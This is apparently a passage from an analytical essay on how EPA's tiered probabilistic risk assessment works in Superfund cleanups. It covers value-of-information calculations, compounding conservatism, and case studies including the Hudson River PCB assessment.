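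The survey could have changed the decision, so it would be unfair to judge the extra work only by its outcome. Risk in the equation is proportional to years in the job, so if the survey had found a mean of about 7 years, with the spread reduced in proportion, the 95th percentile would have dropped to the level of concern. The cleanup also threatened habitat and jobs, which gave the stakeholders reason to want more than a single figure before agreeing to it.

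The simulation also gave the manager information that Tier 1 could not. Interpolating between the percentiles puts the risk above the level of concern for roughly a fifth of the virtual workers in the preliminary run and more than a quarter in the refined run. The team used the ranking of inputs to decide which survey to commission. EPA calls the effort reasonable but gives no costs, so readers can't judge whether it was worth the money.

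The team removes the surface soil from all 5 acres without using the simulation to calculate a cleanup goal, which might have shown that a smaller dig was enough. EPA's site map marks a potential hot spot, and in Chapter 5 EPA describes removing the highest concentrations from the calculation and recalculating the risk until it is acceptable. Dropping the one very high sample and applying Land's formula to the other 14 gives a limit of roughly 3,100 mg/kg. At that concentration, the refined 95th percentile risk would be about 8 in 100,000, below the level of concern. This estimate is rough because the team would first have to find out how far the hot spot extends.

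### The concentration that never varied

The concentration may affect the decision more than any other input. It stays at 8,444 mg/kg throughout, which is 3.6 times the mean of the samples, while the survey changed the 95th percentile by a factor of 1.3.

Risk is proportional to concentration in every version of the calculation, so anyone can rescale EPA's results to other concentrations. The table does this for the sample mean and for a confidence limit from Student's t, the formula for normally distributed data. The last row contains EPA's own figures. Risks are per 100,000, and the level of concern is 10.

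| Concentration used | mg/kg | Tier 1 point estimate | Preliminary 95th percentile | Refined 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2,372 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 95% limit, Student's t | 4,804 | 14 | 9.1 | 12 |
| 95% limit, Land's method | 8,444 | 24 | 16 | 21 |

All three results are below the level of concern with the sample mean. With the limit from Student's t, the point estimate is above that level and the preliminary 95th percentile is slightly below it. In that case, Tier 2 would have supported a different decision from Tier 1, at least until the survey results came in.

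EPA has a good reason for using the confidence limit instead of the sample mean, since the limit protects against sparse sampling. EPA explains in the 1992 bulletin that the limit moves closer to the true mean as the number of samples grows, so choosing it over the sample mean matters less. According to the bulletin, fewer than 10 samples give a poor estimate of the mean, 10 to 20 (the spill area has 15) give a somewhat better one, and 20 to 30 give a fairly consistent one.

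The sample mean is also more likely to be too low than too high when the data are this skewed, because a small sample often misses the rare, very high values that pull up the true mean. The sample of 21,296 mg/kg shows that such values exist at the site, and there may be others. So 5.9 in 100,000 is not a better estimate of the risk. The rescaling does show that 15 samples are too few to tell whether the risk is above or below the level of concern, and the cleanup is a precaution against that uncertainty.

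The choice of formula is harder to defend as simple caution. In the 1992 bulletin's example of 15 chromium samples, one far above the rest, Land's method gives a limit of 502 mg/kg and Student's t gives 325. EPA calls Student's t inappropriate for those data and warns that a limit based on the normal distribution can fall below the true mean if the sampling has missed heavily contaminated areas. This supports using the higher figure at the refuge as well. But EPA's *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) added alternatives to both methods a year after the refuge example appeared.

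The 95% level is a policy choice too. According to *Calculating Site Specific Average Exposure*, a note from Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality, assessors often use a 90% limit to represent average exposure at contaminated sites. For the spill area, the 90% limit from Student's t is about 4,200 mg/kg, compared with 4,800 mg/kg at 95%.

EPA also has a principled reason for keeping the concentration fixed in a one-dimensional simulation. Over many years, workers who move at random around the spill area are all exposed to the same average concentration, though its value is uncertain. If the simulation mixed that uncertainty with the differences between workers, nobody could tell whether a high percentile represented a highly exposed worker or an overestimate of the soil concentration.

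Under this rule, the sensitivity analysis can't detect the importance of the concentration, because an input that never changes has no correlation with the result and doesn't appear in the ranking. The team followed the ranking and surveyed workers. In an appendix, EPA says that incomplete knowledge of concentrations is often the major source of uncertainty in Superfund assessments, and that concentration data are the easiest exposure data to obtain at the vast majority of sites. Taking more soil samples was an obvious option, but the example doesn't mention it.

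The analyst could have revealed the problem without moving to Tier 3 by rerunning the simulation with different fixed concentrations. In a separate example in the same chapter, EPA varies two inputs this way, and the 95th percentile risk ranges from 7 to 35 in 1,000,000. A two-dimensional analysis of the same case gives a 90% interval of 9 to 31 in 1,000,000 for that percentile. With either method, the refuge's manager would have learned how much the result depended on the soil data.

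The manager could also have calculated the average concentration that would change the decision. In the refined simulation, the 95th percentile of risk reaches the level of concern at about 4,000 mg/kg, which is between the sample mean and the confidence limit. If the team had taken 30 samples instead of 15, with the same mean and spread on the logarithmic scale, the confidence limit would have been roughly 4,800 mg/kg. The 95th percentile would then have been about 9 in 100,000 before the survey and 12 in 100,000 after it, and the decision whether to strip all 5 acres would have been much closer.

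## What theory and simulation say about stopping early

The extra work at the refuge was sensible if the team could expect to gain more from it than it cost. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate that gain.

### The value of information

The calculation starts with the expected loss of each choice, which is the loss from every possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The value of perfect information is the difference between two expected losses:

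Value of perfect information = lowest expected loss when deciding now − expected loss when deciding after learning the truth

For imperfect information, such as a study that may be wrong, the last term becomes the expected loss from a decision made after seeing the study's result.

At a hypothetical site, a needless cleanup loses $5 million, a missed cleanup loses $20 million, and the right decision loses nothing. The risk manager thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the risk exceeds the level of concern. Cleaning up has an expected loss of 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, and leaving the site alone has an expected loss of 0.6 × $20 million, or $12 million, so the manager should clean up. Perfect information would remove the remaining $2 million expected loss, so no study of this site can be worth more than that.

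Now suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is excessive. If the result is "excessive", the manager cleans up as planned. If the result is "safe", the probability of excess risk falls to:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

At that probability, leaving the site alone has an expected loss of about $5.5 million, compared with $3.6 million for cleaning up, so the manager still cleans up. Neither study result would change that decision, so the study is worth nothing. It would need to be right more than about 86% of the time to have any value.

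The same study is worth much more at a site where the probability of excess risk is 0.2. Without the study, cleaning up and leaving the site alone both have an expected loss of 4 million dollars. If the manager does the study and cleans up only if the result is "excessive", the expected loss falls to 1.6 million, so the study is worth 2.4 million. The table gives values in millions of dollars for other probabilities.

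| Probability of excess risk | Best choice without a study | Perfect information | Study right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Leave | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | Either | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | Clean up | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Clean up | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Clean up | 1.0 | 0 |

Perfect information is worth the same at 0.1 as at 0.6, but the study has value only at 0.1. So the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a particular study is worth doing. This supports the guidance's requirement that a simulation be able to influence the decision.

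The example gives less support to the idea that analysis is most useful when an estimate is close to the level of concern. If the manager's best estimate is exactly at that level, and the true risk is equally likely to be higher or lower, the probability of excess risk is 0.5 and this study is worth nothing. Study is most valuable when that probability is 0.2, which is 5 / (5 + 20), because the loss from a missed cleanup is four times the loss from a needless one. With different losses, study would be most valuable at a different probability.

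The probability in the calculation is hard to estimate because it has to describe uncertainty about the true RME risk, whereas a Tier 2 simulation normally gives the share of people whose risk exceeds the level of concern. Tier 3 confidence limits are closer to what the manager needs, but they come too late for the earlier decisions. At Tier 1 the manager has to estimate the probability by judgement and also put a dollar figure on missed illness. Rough figures may be enough, since in the example any probability above 0.5 leads to the same conclusion about the study.

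### EPA's version of the calculation

EPA covers the value of information in Appendix D of the 2001 guidance, along with two-dimensional simulation, geostatistics and Bayesian analysis, which revises probabilities as new data come in. Because these are Tier 3 methods, a manager at the first decision point may never read that appendix. Appendix A, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), describes sensitivity analysis as a key feature of determining the value of information. It advises managers to consider which inputs most influence the result and what it would cost to learn more about them.

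That is hard to do with the simplest Tier 1 method, the sensitivity ratio, which measures how much the risk changes when one input changes by a given percentage. In the usual risk equation, every input in the numerator has a ratio of 1. Doubling either the drinking rate or the concentration doubles the risk, whether the assessor knows the value well or has guessed it. *Sensitivity Analysis* therefore suggests weighting the ratio by how widely each input ranges.

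One of EPA's illustrations comes close to a value-of-information argument. In a two-dimensional simulation, the average soil concentration contributes most to the uncertainty in the 95th percentile of risk. When the number of soil samples increases from 25 to 50, the 90% confidence interval for that percentile narrows and falls entirely below 1 in 100,000. But EPA assumes that the new samples would have the same mean and spread as the old ones. A full value-of-information calculation would also include the chance that the new samples are higher, and would assign a loss to each wrong decision.

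A fixed confidence level for stopping only makes sense for a particular balance of losses. EPA also gives the example of stopping when the team is 95% confident that the RME risk is below the level of concern. This works well at the invented site, where a 0.05 probability that the risk exceeds that level makes the study worthless. If a missed cleanup lost $95 million instead of $20 million, however, both choices would have an expected loss of $4.75 million at that probability. The 80% study would then be worth $2.85 million, and this would be one of the worst times to stop.

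### How high-end inputs compound

Even without a probability, a manager can stop at Tier 1 if the point estimate is known to overestimate the risk. The next step is to establish by how much.

Suppose the risk is the product of n independent inputs, each lognormally distributed with the same spread, and the assessor sets every input at its 95th percentile. Let σ be the standard deviation of each input's natural logarithm. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each input is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the point estimate is n × 1.645σ above the median risk. Independent spreads add more slowly, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of risk is only σ√n. Dividing one by the other gives the percentile:

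Percentile of the point estimate = Φ(1.645 × √n)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of the point estimate to the true 95th percentile of risk. When σ is 0.5, an input's 95th percentile is 2.3 times its median, much like the spread in the earlier drinking water example. When σ is 1, it is 5.2 times the median.

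| Inputs set at the 95th percentile | Percentile of the point estimate | Chance of a higher risk | Overshoot, σ = 0.5 | Overshoot, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 10 | 94 |

The percentile depends only on the number of inputs, but the overshoot also depends on how widely they vary. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared the two measures algebraically for products of lognormal inputs and in five published simulation analyses. The compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. The overshoot matters more for a decision to stop, because the manager has to compare a risk with a threshold. An estimate at the 99.8th percentile might be under three times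 the 95th percentile or eight times it.

The formula also exaggerates the effect when one input dominates. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that compounding depends on the inputs' relative uncertainties as well as on their number and the percentile chosen. If three inputs have σ values of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, setting all of them at the 95th percentile gives the 98.7th percentile of risk, compared with the 99.8th if the σ values are equal. Similarly, at the refuge, years in the job dominated the result and the point estimate was near the 99th percentile.

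The inputs may not be independent either. If the people who drank the most water also stayed longest and lived over the worst contamination, multiplying the three 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of risk, with no compounding.

### The charge of excessive caution

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that EPA's methods undermined its own policy. As they described it, EPA had decided that the risk remaining after a cleanup should fall within its acceptable range, and that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal. EPA then issued methods and exposure factors whose cautious assumptions compound to produce estimates beyond the RME. In their view, the resulting cleanups protect people far more than the policy requires.

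The arithmetic supports them if the target is the 90th to 95th percentile, since just two inputs at their 95th percentiles put the result at the 99th. Their case is weaker under the 2001 guidance, which lets the risk manager choose a percentile as high as the 99.9th. Four such inputs are needed to exceed that limit. EPA's method also keeps some inputs, such as body weight, at average values.

In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) found that EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean inputs did at 141 Superfund sites. No single assumption has to be extreme to produce that factor, because three inputs each set at three times their mean would produce it when multiplied together. With mean inputs, over 40% of the sites requiring cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup is discretionary.

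That is strong evidence that the choice of inputs affects decisions. It doesn't show that 40% of the cleanups were unnecessary, since Superfund is meant to protect highly exposed people and a mean doesn't describe their exposure. The other sites matter just as much for deciding when to stop, because at more than half of the sites requiring cleanup, even a 27-fold change in the estimate would have left the requirement in place. A simulation of exposure would probably have had little effect on whether to clean them up.

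Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* argued in 1989 that critics had understated the chance of a risk estimate being too low. They had claimed that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the final estimate has only a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. That figure counts only the cases where all five inputs are too low together, but one input could be low enough to outweigh the other four. For three lognormal inputs, Finkel put the estimate at the 99.8th percentile, which agrees with the formula above.

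Finkel compared this result for three inputs with the critics' figure for five, which exaggerates their error. For three inputs, the chance that the estimate is too low is about 1 in 460, not the 1 in 8,000 that the critics' shortcut gives. For five, it is about 1 in 8,500, not 1 in 3 million. The shortcut is still far off, but five high-end inputs do produce a very cautious estimate.

His second argument is that the mean risk can be much higher than the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is one death a year, with a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The mean is 2.62, because the high possibility adds much more than the low one subtracts. With wider uncertainty, the mean can exceed even the 95th percentile, which would seem a cautious choice. In Finkel's example, three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the lognormal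 formula gives a mean risk about four times the 95th percentile.

*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, one committee member's appendix to the National Academies' 1994 report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, argues that if each input's 95th percentile is below its mean, adding more steps makes the result less cautious relative to the mean. This is correct, but for a lognormal input it requires σ to be above about 3.3, which puts the 95th percentile at more than 200 times the median. Drinking rates and years in one home vary far less than that. The argument could apply to toxicity, where the uncertainty may be huge, but it doesn't justify combining several high-end exposure inputs.

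Both sides accept that some wrong decisions do more harm than others. Finkel notes that describing an uncertain risk by its 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Another text from the National Academies argues for mean estimates, which it says would minimize the social cost of errors. It says upper bounds lead to overinvestment in controlling risk but also to lower health risks. The best choice depends partly on whether money is limited. If it is, a needless cleanup can waste 5 million dollars and also use up funds that another site needs.

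The critics' most troubling point for a screening tier is that the degree of caution varies from one estimate to another. Nichols and Zeckhauser warned in *Perils of Prudence* that low risks may be strictly regulated while more serious ones go uncontrolled. Finkel agreed on this point. Assessors might assume at every site that the most exposed person drinks water from the edge of the property. This overstates the risk considerably if the nearest resident lives hundreds of yards away, but it is almost accurate if someone lives at the boundary. Two sites could then have the same point estimate, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is too low at one site and a 1 in 10 chance at the other. Only a closer look at each site would reveal the difference, and the tiered approach doesn't require a closer look when the estimate is clearly below the level of concern.

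### When the first estimate is too low

An underestimate at Tier 1 can end the assessment, so the tiered approach is safe only if the first estimate errs on the high side. It may not if the assessor uses average inputs, leaves out a pathway or chooses the wrong model.

Chen, Jung and colleagues (2026) show the effect of using average inputs in *A Probabilistic Framework for Multimedia Dioxin Risk Assessment in Susceptible Populations*, a study of dioxin from three waste incinerators in central Taiwan. They mapped cancer risk across 139,287 grid cells, using average intakes of air and food. They then simulated how risk varies among people in the cell at the 95th percentile of the map, using intake data for 7,058 members of the general population and 1,879 schoolchildren. They also weighted early-life exposure by a factor of ten at age one and three from ages two to fifteen. The risks in the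 table are per 100 million.

| | General population | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Average intake, no age factor | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Average intake with age factor | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Simulated mean | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| Simulated 95th percentile | 6.6 | 0.63 |

The simulated 95th percentile was 4.6 times the point estimate for the general population (4.7 by the rounded figures in the table) and 2.1 times for schoolchildren. In an EPA assessment, the point estimate would be expected to fall at or above the 90th percentile. Here it was below the mean for the general population and close to the mean for schoolchildren, because the people in the cell were average even though the cell was a high-end location.

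The comparison is harder to interpret for the general population than for schoolchildren. Chen and colleagues gave each person the age factor for their current age, although everyone is a toddler for only a short part of life. Some of the simulated spread probably comes from differences between ages, which would even out over a lifetime. This may also explain why the simulated mean was 1.5 times the point estimate. Among schoolchildren, who all had the same factor, the mean and the point estimate almost agree, and the whole gap comes from the spread in intake.

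None of this changed the conclusion, because every simulated risk was below 1 in 1,000,000. The point estimate for the general population was about one-seventieth of that benchmark, a margin far larger than the error. The worst cell on the map, at 12 per 100 million, would reach about 57 if the simulation raised it by the same factor, still below the benchmark of 100. An assessor would have been right to stop at the average estimate because the margin was so wide, whereas EPA usually relies on cautious inputs to justify stopping.

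If risk is lognormal, its 95th percentile is never more than 3.9 times its mean, however widely it varies. A manager who screens with accurate mean inputs could therefore protect the 95th percentile by requiring an estimate no higher than a quarter of the level of concern. That margin wouldn't protect the top of the RME range, because the 99.9th percentile of a lognormal risk can be more than 100 times the mean.

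Omitting an exposure pathway can eliminate the safety margin in an otherwise cautious estimate. In the dioxin study, food accounted for more than 75% of the cancer risk, so an assessor who considered only inhalation would have understated the total by a factor of more than four. Finkel gives similar examples from the 1980s, including some contaminated water supplies from which a person may inhale more of the chemical in the shower than they swallow. In the earlier example of three inputs with σ at 0.5, the point estimate was 2.8 times the 95th percentile of risk. Omitting a pathway that carries more than about two-thirds of the total risk would cancel that overshoot.

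Moving to Tier 2 wouldn't help if the simulation covered the same pathways as Tier 1. EPA's appendix partly covers this problem. It suggests that pathways contributing very little to the Tier 1 risk, for example less than 5%, may need less attention in later tiers, but warns that a pathway that looks minor on average may be a major contributor for some people. An assessor who drops such a pathway at Tier 1 won't find those people at Tier 2.

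A wrong model can distort a risk estimate as much as a missing pathway can. For vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, a straight line fitted to the high doses in an animal study gave a potency one-ninth of that from a line fitted to later low-dose results. The body converts the chemical into a more dangerous substance using an enzyme that becomes saturated at high doses, so the effect levels off. Finkel uses the case to show that EPA's straight-line assumption isn't always cautious. The dioxin study also compared two air dispersion models on the same weather and terrain data, and the older one gave a risk about three times as high. The older model overstated the risk, which is the cautious direction, but an assessor with only one of the models wouldn't have known the size or direction of the error.

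More complicated models can create false confidence too. In 1987 EPA cut its potency estimate for methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8 after adopting a biological model with 46 parameters, each fixed at its best estimate. Finkel reports that two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times with plausible ranges for the parameters. The 95th percentile of potency was more than ten times EPA's revised figure, and higher than its original one. The new model may well have been better science, but using single values hid how uncertain its results were.

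The largest omission on Finkel's list is variation in human susceptibility, which every Superfund tier also omits because the slope factor stays fixed. He cites preliminary evidence that about 5% of people are roughly 25 times more susceptible to carcinogens than the average person. Even if the standard potency value is high enough for 95% of people, he calculates that the risk to the most susceptible 1% is at least four times higher than estimated. Cautious exposure inputs may compensate for this by accident. If so, replacing them with realistic distributions would make the final risk estimate less protective, even though the exposure calculation would be more accurate.

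### Other ways to order the analysis

One alternative is to calculate bounds before assuming any distributions. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, illustrates why with an analyst who knows only that one input is between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.3 and 0.5. The analyst can conclude only that their product is between 0.06 and 0.2. When Ferson put the problem to an online group of risk analysts, about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this answer. Almost a third suggested a probabilistic approach, mostly a Monte Carlo simulation with every value in each range equally likely. Such a simulation makes the middle of the product's range look more probable than the ends, although the analyst has no evidence for this.

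Unknown dependence between inputs causes a similar problem. In another of Ferson's examples, the analyst knows the distributions of two inputs exactly and wants the probability that their product exceeds 14. That probability is 6.5% if the inputs are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 25% if nobody knows how they are related. Trying a range of correlations doesn't cover every possibility, because inputs can depend on each other in ways that a correlation doesn't capture.

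Starting with bounds would suit a site whose whole range of risk falls on one side of the level of concern. The manager could stop without choosing any distributions, and the upper and lower limits would guard against errors in both directions.

EPA could fairly answer that bounds reflecting the real uncertainty are often too wide to be useful. If the concentration in the earlier drinking water example ranges from 0.05 to 0.10 mg per litre, the drinking rate from 0.5 to 4 litres a day, and the time in one home from 1 to 70 years, the risk ranges from about 0.02 to 27 in 100,000. That range includes both trivial risks and risks well above the usual trigger for cleanup. EPA could add that it already compares highest and lowest estimates for wildlife, but this also suggests the method is practical. An assessor could calculate human health bounds in a few minutes from information already collected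 for the point estimate. Missing an exposure pathway would invalidate the bounds, as it would a point estimate.

The World Health Organization's 2008 guidance on uncertainty in exposure assessment has more steps before simulation than EPA's approach. It starts with a screening assessment based on default assumptions (Tier 0), followed by a systematic qualitative review of the sources of uncertainty (Tier 1). Tier 2 uses ranges and sensitivity analysis to measure their effect, and Tier 3 introduces probability distributions. The main advantage over EPA's order is the separate qualitative tier, where an assessor might notice a missing pathway that simulation would not reveal. EPA would probably reply that its own Tier 1 already includes a discussion of uncertainty and a sensitivity analysis, so another formal stage would add paperwork. The World Health Organization's approach also has the same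 weakness as EPA's, because a site that passes the first screen doesn't go on to the qualitative review.

The National Research Council proposed a bigger change in *Science and Decisions* (2009). It advised EPA to start with the decision and the options for dealing with the problem, and then plan an assessment detailed enough to choose among them. A value-of-information calculation requires the same order, because a manager can't tell whether a study might change a decision without knowing the options. With this approach, a manager could go straight to an advanced method at one site and run no simulation at another.

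Superfund already develops cleanup options while the site investigation is under way, so a manager could list them before commissioning a simulation. At the refuge, a list that included digging out only the hot spot would have given the manager a reason to sample the soil before running any simulation. EPA could reply that managers already consider what an analysis would add when they prepare workplans and reach decision points, and that starting every site with the same simple estimate keeps the process consistent and cheap. Consistency matters when companies and residents may challenge the result, but a point estimate gives the manager little information about the options.

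## What more analysis found and cost at real sites

EPA published a point estimate and a simulation together for the upper Hudson River in New York, so readers can see where the point estimate fell on the simulated distribution. The assessment came out about two years before the 2001 guidance but followed a similar order. EPA made point estimates for each route of exposure it assessed, then simulated only the most important one, eating fish.

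### A decade of study on the Hudson

From 1957 to 1975, two General Electric factories released between 209,000 and 1.3 million pounds of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) into the river. PCBs are industrial chemicals that build up in fish, and EPA classes them as probable human carcinogens. New York State banned fishing in the upper river in 1976. According to EPA's *Revised Human Health Risk Assessment* (2000), the agency made an interim decision in 1984 to take no action on the river sediment and reopened that decision in December 1990.

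EPA had its first point estimates by August 1991. The estimated lifetime cancer risk from regularly eating the fish was 2 in 100 if the fish stayed as contaminated as in the late 1980s, and 2 in 1,000 if PCB levels fell as projected over 30 years. Even the lower estimate is 20 times the 1 in 10,000 risk that usually triggers cleanup. Under the criteria EPA later adopted, a manager confident in these estimates could have gone straight to choosing a remedy.

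EPA instead spent most of the 1990s collecting data and modelling how PCB levels would change in water, sediment and fish. In November 2000, after nine years of work, its RME point estimate was 1.4 in 1,000, roughly a third below the lower of the two 1991 figures.

The work was still useful. The two 1991 figures differed by a factor of ten because of the fish concentration alone, and EPA needed forecasts to judge how far the river would recover without a cleanup. But it consisted of data collection and environmental modelling, which would have been just as useful with a point estimate as with a simulation.

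### Who wanted the simulation

According to EPA's 2014 white paper, the regional office in New York chose a probabilistic assessment because of the site's size and complexity and the high public interest. The paper doesn't mention a borderline estimate, the usual reason for a simulation under the guidance.

General Electric, the responsible party, also supported the Monte Carlo analysis that EPA proposed in its plan for the assessment. In *Comments of General Electric Company on Hudson River Reassessment RI/FS* (Schweiger, Haggard and colleagues, August 1998), the company urged EPA to abandon the point estimates, which the company expected to be too cautious. It wanted EPA to model variability and uncertainty separately and to quantify the uncertainty in PCB toxicity. It also proposed different inputs, including fish consumption rates from a survey of anglers in Maine and a cancer slope factor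 based on studies of people instead of rats.

EPA kept the point estimates and its own toxicity values. It did not do a two-dimensional analysis. EPA's *Executive Summary Human Health Risk Assessment* (1999) explains that the agency lacked the information to define uncertainty distributions for several important inputs, such as how many years people keep fishing.

Instead, EPA repeated a one-dimensional simulation with different assumptions:

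- four surveys of how much fish anglers eat
- two ways of estimating how long they keep fishing
- three sets of fish concentrations, for the most contaminated stretch, the least contaminated stretch and an average
- three values for the share of PCBs lost in cooking (0, 20 and 40%)

These make 72 combinations, and EPA simulated 10,000 anglers for each, or 720,000 in all. The base case used a New York angler survey and average contaminant concentrations in fish, and assumed that cooking removes 20% of the contaminant. The table gives the cancer risk per 100,000 people, for comparison with the usual trigger of 10.

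| Percentile of anglers | Lowest of the 72 runs | Base case | Highest of the 72 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 50th | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| 90th | 7 | 50 | 200 |
| 95th | 11 | 87 | 310 |
| 99th | 30 | 400 | 1,000 |

### Where the point estimate fell

The RME point estimate, at 140 in 100,000, is between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the base case, near the 97th by interpolation. It is 1.6 times the 95th percentile, so General Electric was right that the point estimate would be cautious, but it was only modestly so. This is partly because EPA used high values for fish consumption (51 half-pound meals a year), years of fishing (40) and cooking loss (none), but combined them with average body weights and fish concentrations averaged over the whole upper river.

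The match is inexact, partly because the point estimate covers someone who eats the fish from early childhood, while the simulated anglers start at age 10. EPA had also updated its fish forecasts by November 2000 and recalculated the point estimates, but it kept the simulation from August 1999. EPA said the old and new forecasts differed by at most a factor of two. Doubling every simulated risk would put the point estimate near the 93rd percentile, and halving every risk would put it near the 98th, both still within the RME range.

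EPA's figures for illnesses other than cancer are less consistent. The summary gives a hazard index (the sum of the hazard quotients) of 82 at the 95th percentile of the base case, but a later chapter gives 137. The second figure almost matches the summary's 99th percentile, so the chapter may have mislabeled it. The point estimates were 104 for a young child, 71 for an adolescent and 65 for an adult. The simulated anglers are at least 10 years old, so the adolescent and adult estimates are the fairer comparison. Both fall between the 90th and 95th percentiles in the summary.

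### Whether the simulation changed anything

The simulation did not weaken the case for a cleanup. The 95th percentile of cancer risk was almost nine times the usual trigger in the base case, and slightly above it even in the lowest of the 72 runs. Someone who accepted the most favourable assumptions and chose the 90th percentile could have argued that the cancer risk, at 7 in 100,000, was tolerable. But the median hazard index in the lowest run was about 2, above the reference level of 1, so the typical angler's exposure would still have been a concern.

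The runs did help with one dispute, over how much fish people eat. With the Maine survey that General Electric preferred, the 95th percentile of cancer risk fell from 87 to 52 in 100,000, which is still five times the usual trigger. This supports the peer reviewer who told EPA in 2010 that probabilistic methods could show the parties which disagreements don't matter. But because risk is proportional to the amount of fish eaten, EPA could have reached the same conclusion by putting the lower consumption rate into the point estimate.

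The company's objection to the toxicity values mattered more, but the simulation couldn't address it because it held the slope factor fixed. EPA reports a 30-fold range in cancer potency among the four commercial PCB mixtures tested in one strain of rat. The 95th percentile of risk varied 28-fold across the 72 runs, so the simulation left out an uncertainty about as large as all those it included. It also left out errors in the fish forecasts beyond the differences between locations, and EPA thought those forecasts were more likely to be too low than too high.

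In a letter accompanying the final assessment, EPA said it was using the results to set acceptable PCB levels, from which it would develop cleanup options. A point estimate can also provide such levels, by working backwards from an acceptable risk to a concentration. But the simulation showed that levels based on the RME estimate would protect a small, highly exposed share of anglers rather than an impossible worst case.

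EPA also says that involving the community early and throughout, and presenting the probabilistic results carefully, improved public acceptance and understanding. It reports no survey or other measure of either, so this is the agency's own impression.

EPA assessed some of the river's risks using only point estimates, without simulation. For the 83 miles from Troy to Poughkeepsie, the RME point estimate was 7 in 10,000. For contact with sediment, water and air in the upper river, the highest estimate was 9 in 1,000,000. Stopping at point estimates seems reasonable under the later guidance, since the first figure is well above the usual trigger and the others are well below it. By the same reasoning, EPA could have stopped with the point estimate for fish from the upper river.

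### Other contaminated rivers and ponds

Simon (1999) compared point estimates with Monte Carlo percentiles at Sangamo-Weston, a Superfund site in South Carolina where people were also at risk from eating contaminated fish. The site's baseline risk assessment had included a simulation as early as 1993. Sangamo-Weston had a lot of local data for a Superfund site, so it would be a poor guide to what a simulation requires at a site with a few dozen samples.

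The Housatonic River in Massachusetts and Connecticut, another General Electric site, is more useful as evidence about timing. EPA's *Ecological Risk Assessment Fact Sheet Housatonic River Rest of River* reports that a federal court approved a settlement in October 2000 requiring EPA to carry out the risk assessments and a modelling study for the downstream part of the river. Public peer review had to come before anyone considered cleanup options. The human health assessment was ready for comment and peer review in June 2003 (EPA 2003), 32 months after the court approved the settlement.

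Cleanup upstream went ahead without waiting for the assessment. General Electric cleaned up the first half mile between 1999 and 2002, and EPA then began on the next mile and a half. Dividing the river this way limited how much of the cleanup a long assessment could delay, although people downstream still had to wait.

In *Probabilistic risk assessment of sustainable fish consumption at sediment sites*, Ruffle, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) simulated the risk from eating resident fish at Portland Harbor, a very large site on a major Oregon river, and at Koppers Pond, a very small site in New York. PCBs in fish are the main reason for the sediment cleanup at both sites. The simulation used a range of sustainable consumption rates. Sustainability matters most at a small pond, which can't supply many people with a large catch year after year. A standard consumption rate may therefore be higher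 than anyone could sustain there, and a rough calculation of how many fish the pond produces might show this before anyone builds a simulation.

This journal study covered sites where concern about PCBs in fish already shaped the cleanup. It shows that analysts still use these methods on Superfund problems, but it isn't evidence that a risk manager moved up a tier and then made a different decision.

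### EPA's case studies from other programmes

Only two of the 16 case studies in EPA's 2014 white paper come from Superfund, and both describe parts of the same Hudson assessment. That assessment predates the guidance, which was already 13 years old when the white paper came out. EPA may have left out later assessments, if there were any, but the white paper has no example of a site manager using the three tiers as written.

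Pesticides provide the clearest contrast with the Hudson. Until 1998, EPA's pesticide office used a method that assumed farmers treated the whole crop, that all of it carried the maximum legal residue, and that people ate a reasonably high amount of it. The office then switched to a simulation based on survey data about diets and residues. In most of the cases it had reviewed by 2014, the simulated exposure at the 99.9th percentile was significantly lower than the old method's single figure.

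If Superfund point estimates were that extreme, many would exceed the RME range, and simulation could reverse many cleanup decisions. The Hudson estimate was far more moderate because EPA used local data and kept some inputs at their averages. How much a simulation adds therefore depends heavily on how the agency built the first estimate, so results from one programme may not carry over to another.

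EPA also simulated children's exposure to arsenic from playground equipment and decks made of treated wood. A preliminary sensitivity analysis identified six critical inputs, including how much residue passes from the wood to a child's skin and how often children wash their hands. The later two-dimensional analysis gave results similar to point estimates from several other organizations. It was more useful for comparing remedies. The results suggested that sealing the wood would reduce exposure most and that more frequent hand washing could also help. EPA used the analysis in decisions about the preservative and in advice to homeowners.

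Unlike the Hudson results, the treated wood study shows that a simulation can help a manager choose what to do about a risk even when its estimate of the risk's size agrees with the point estimate.

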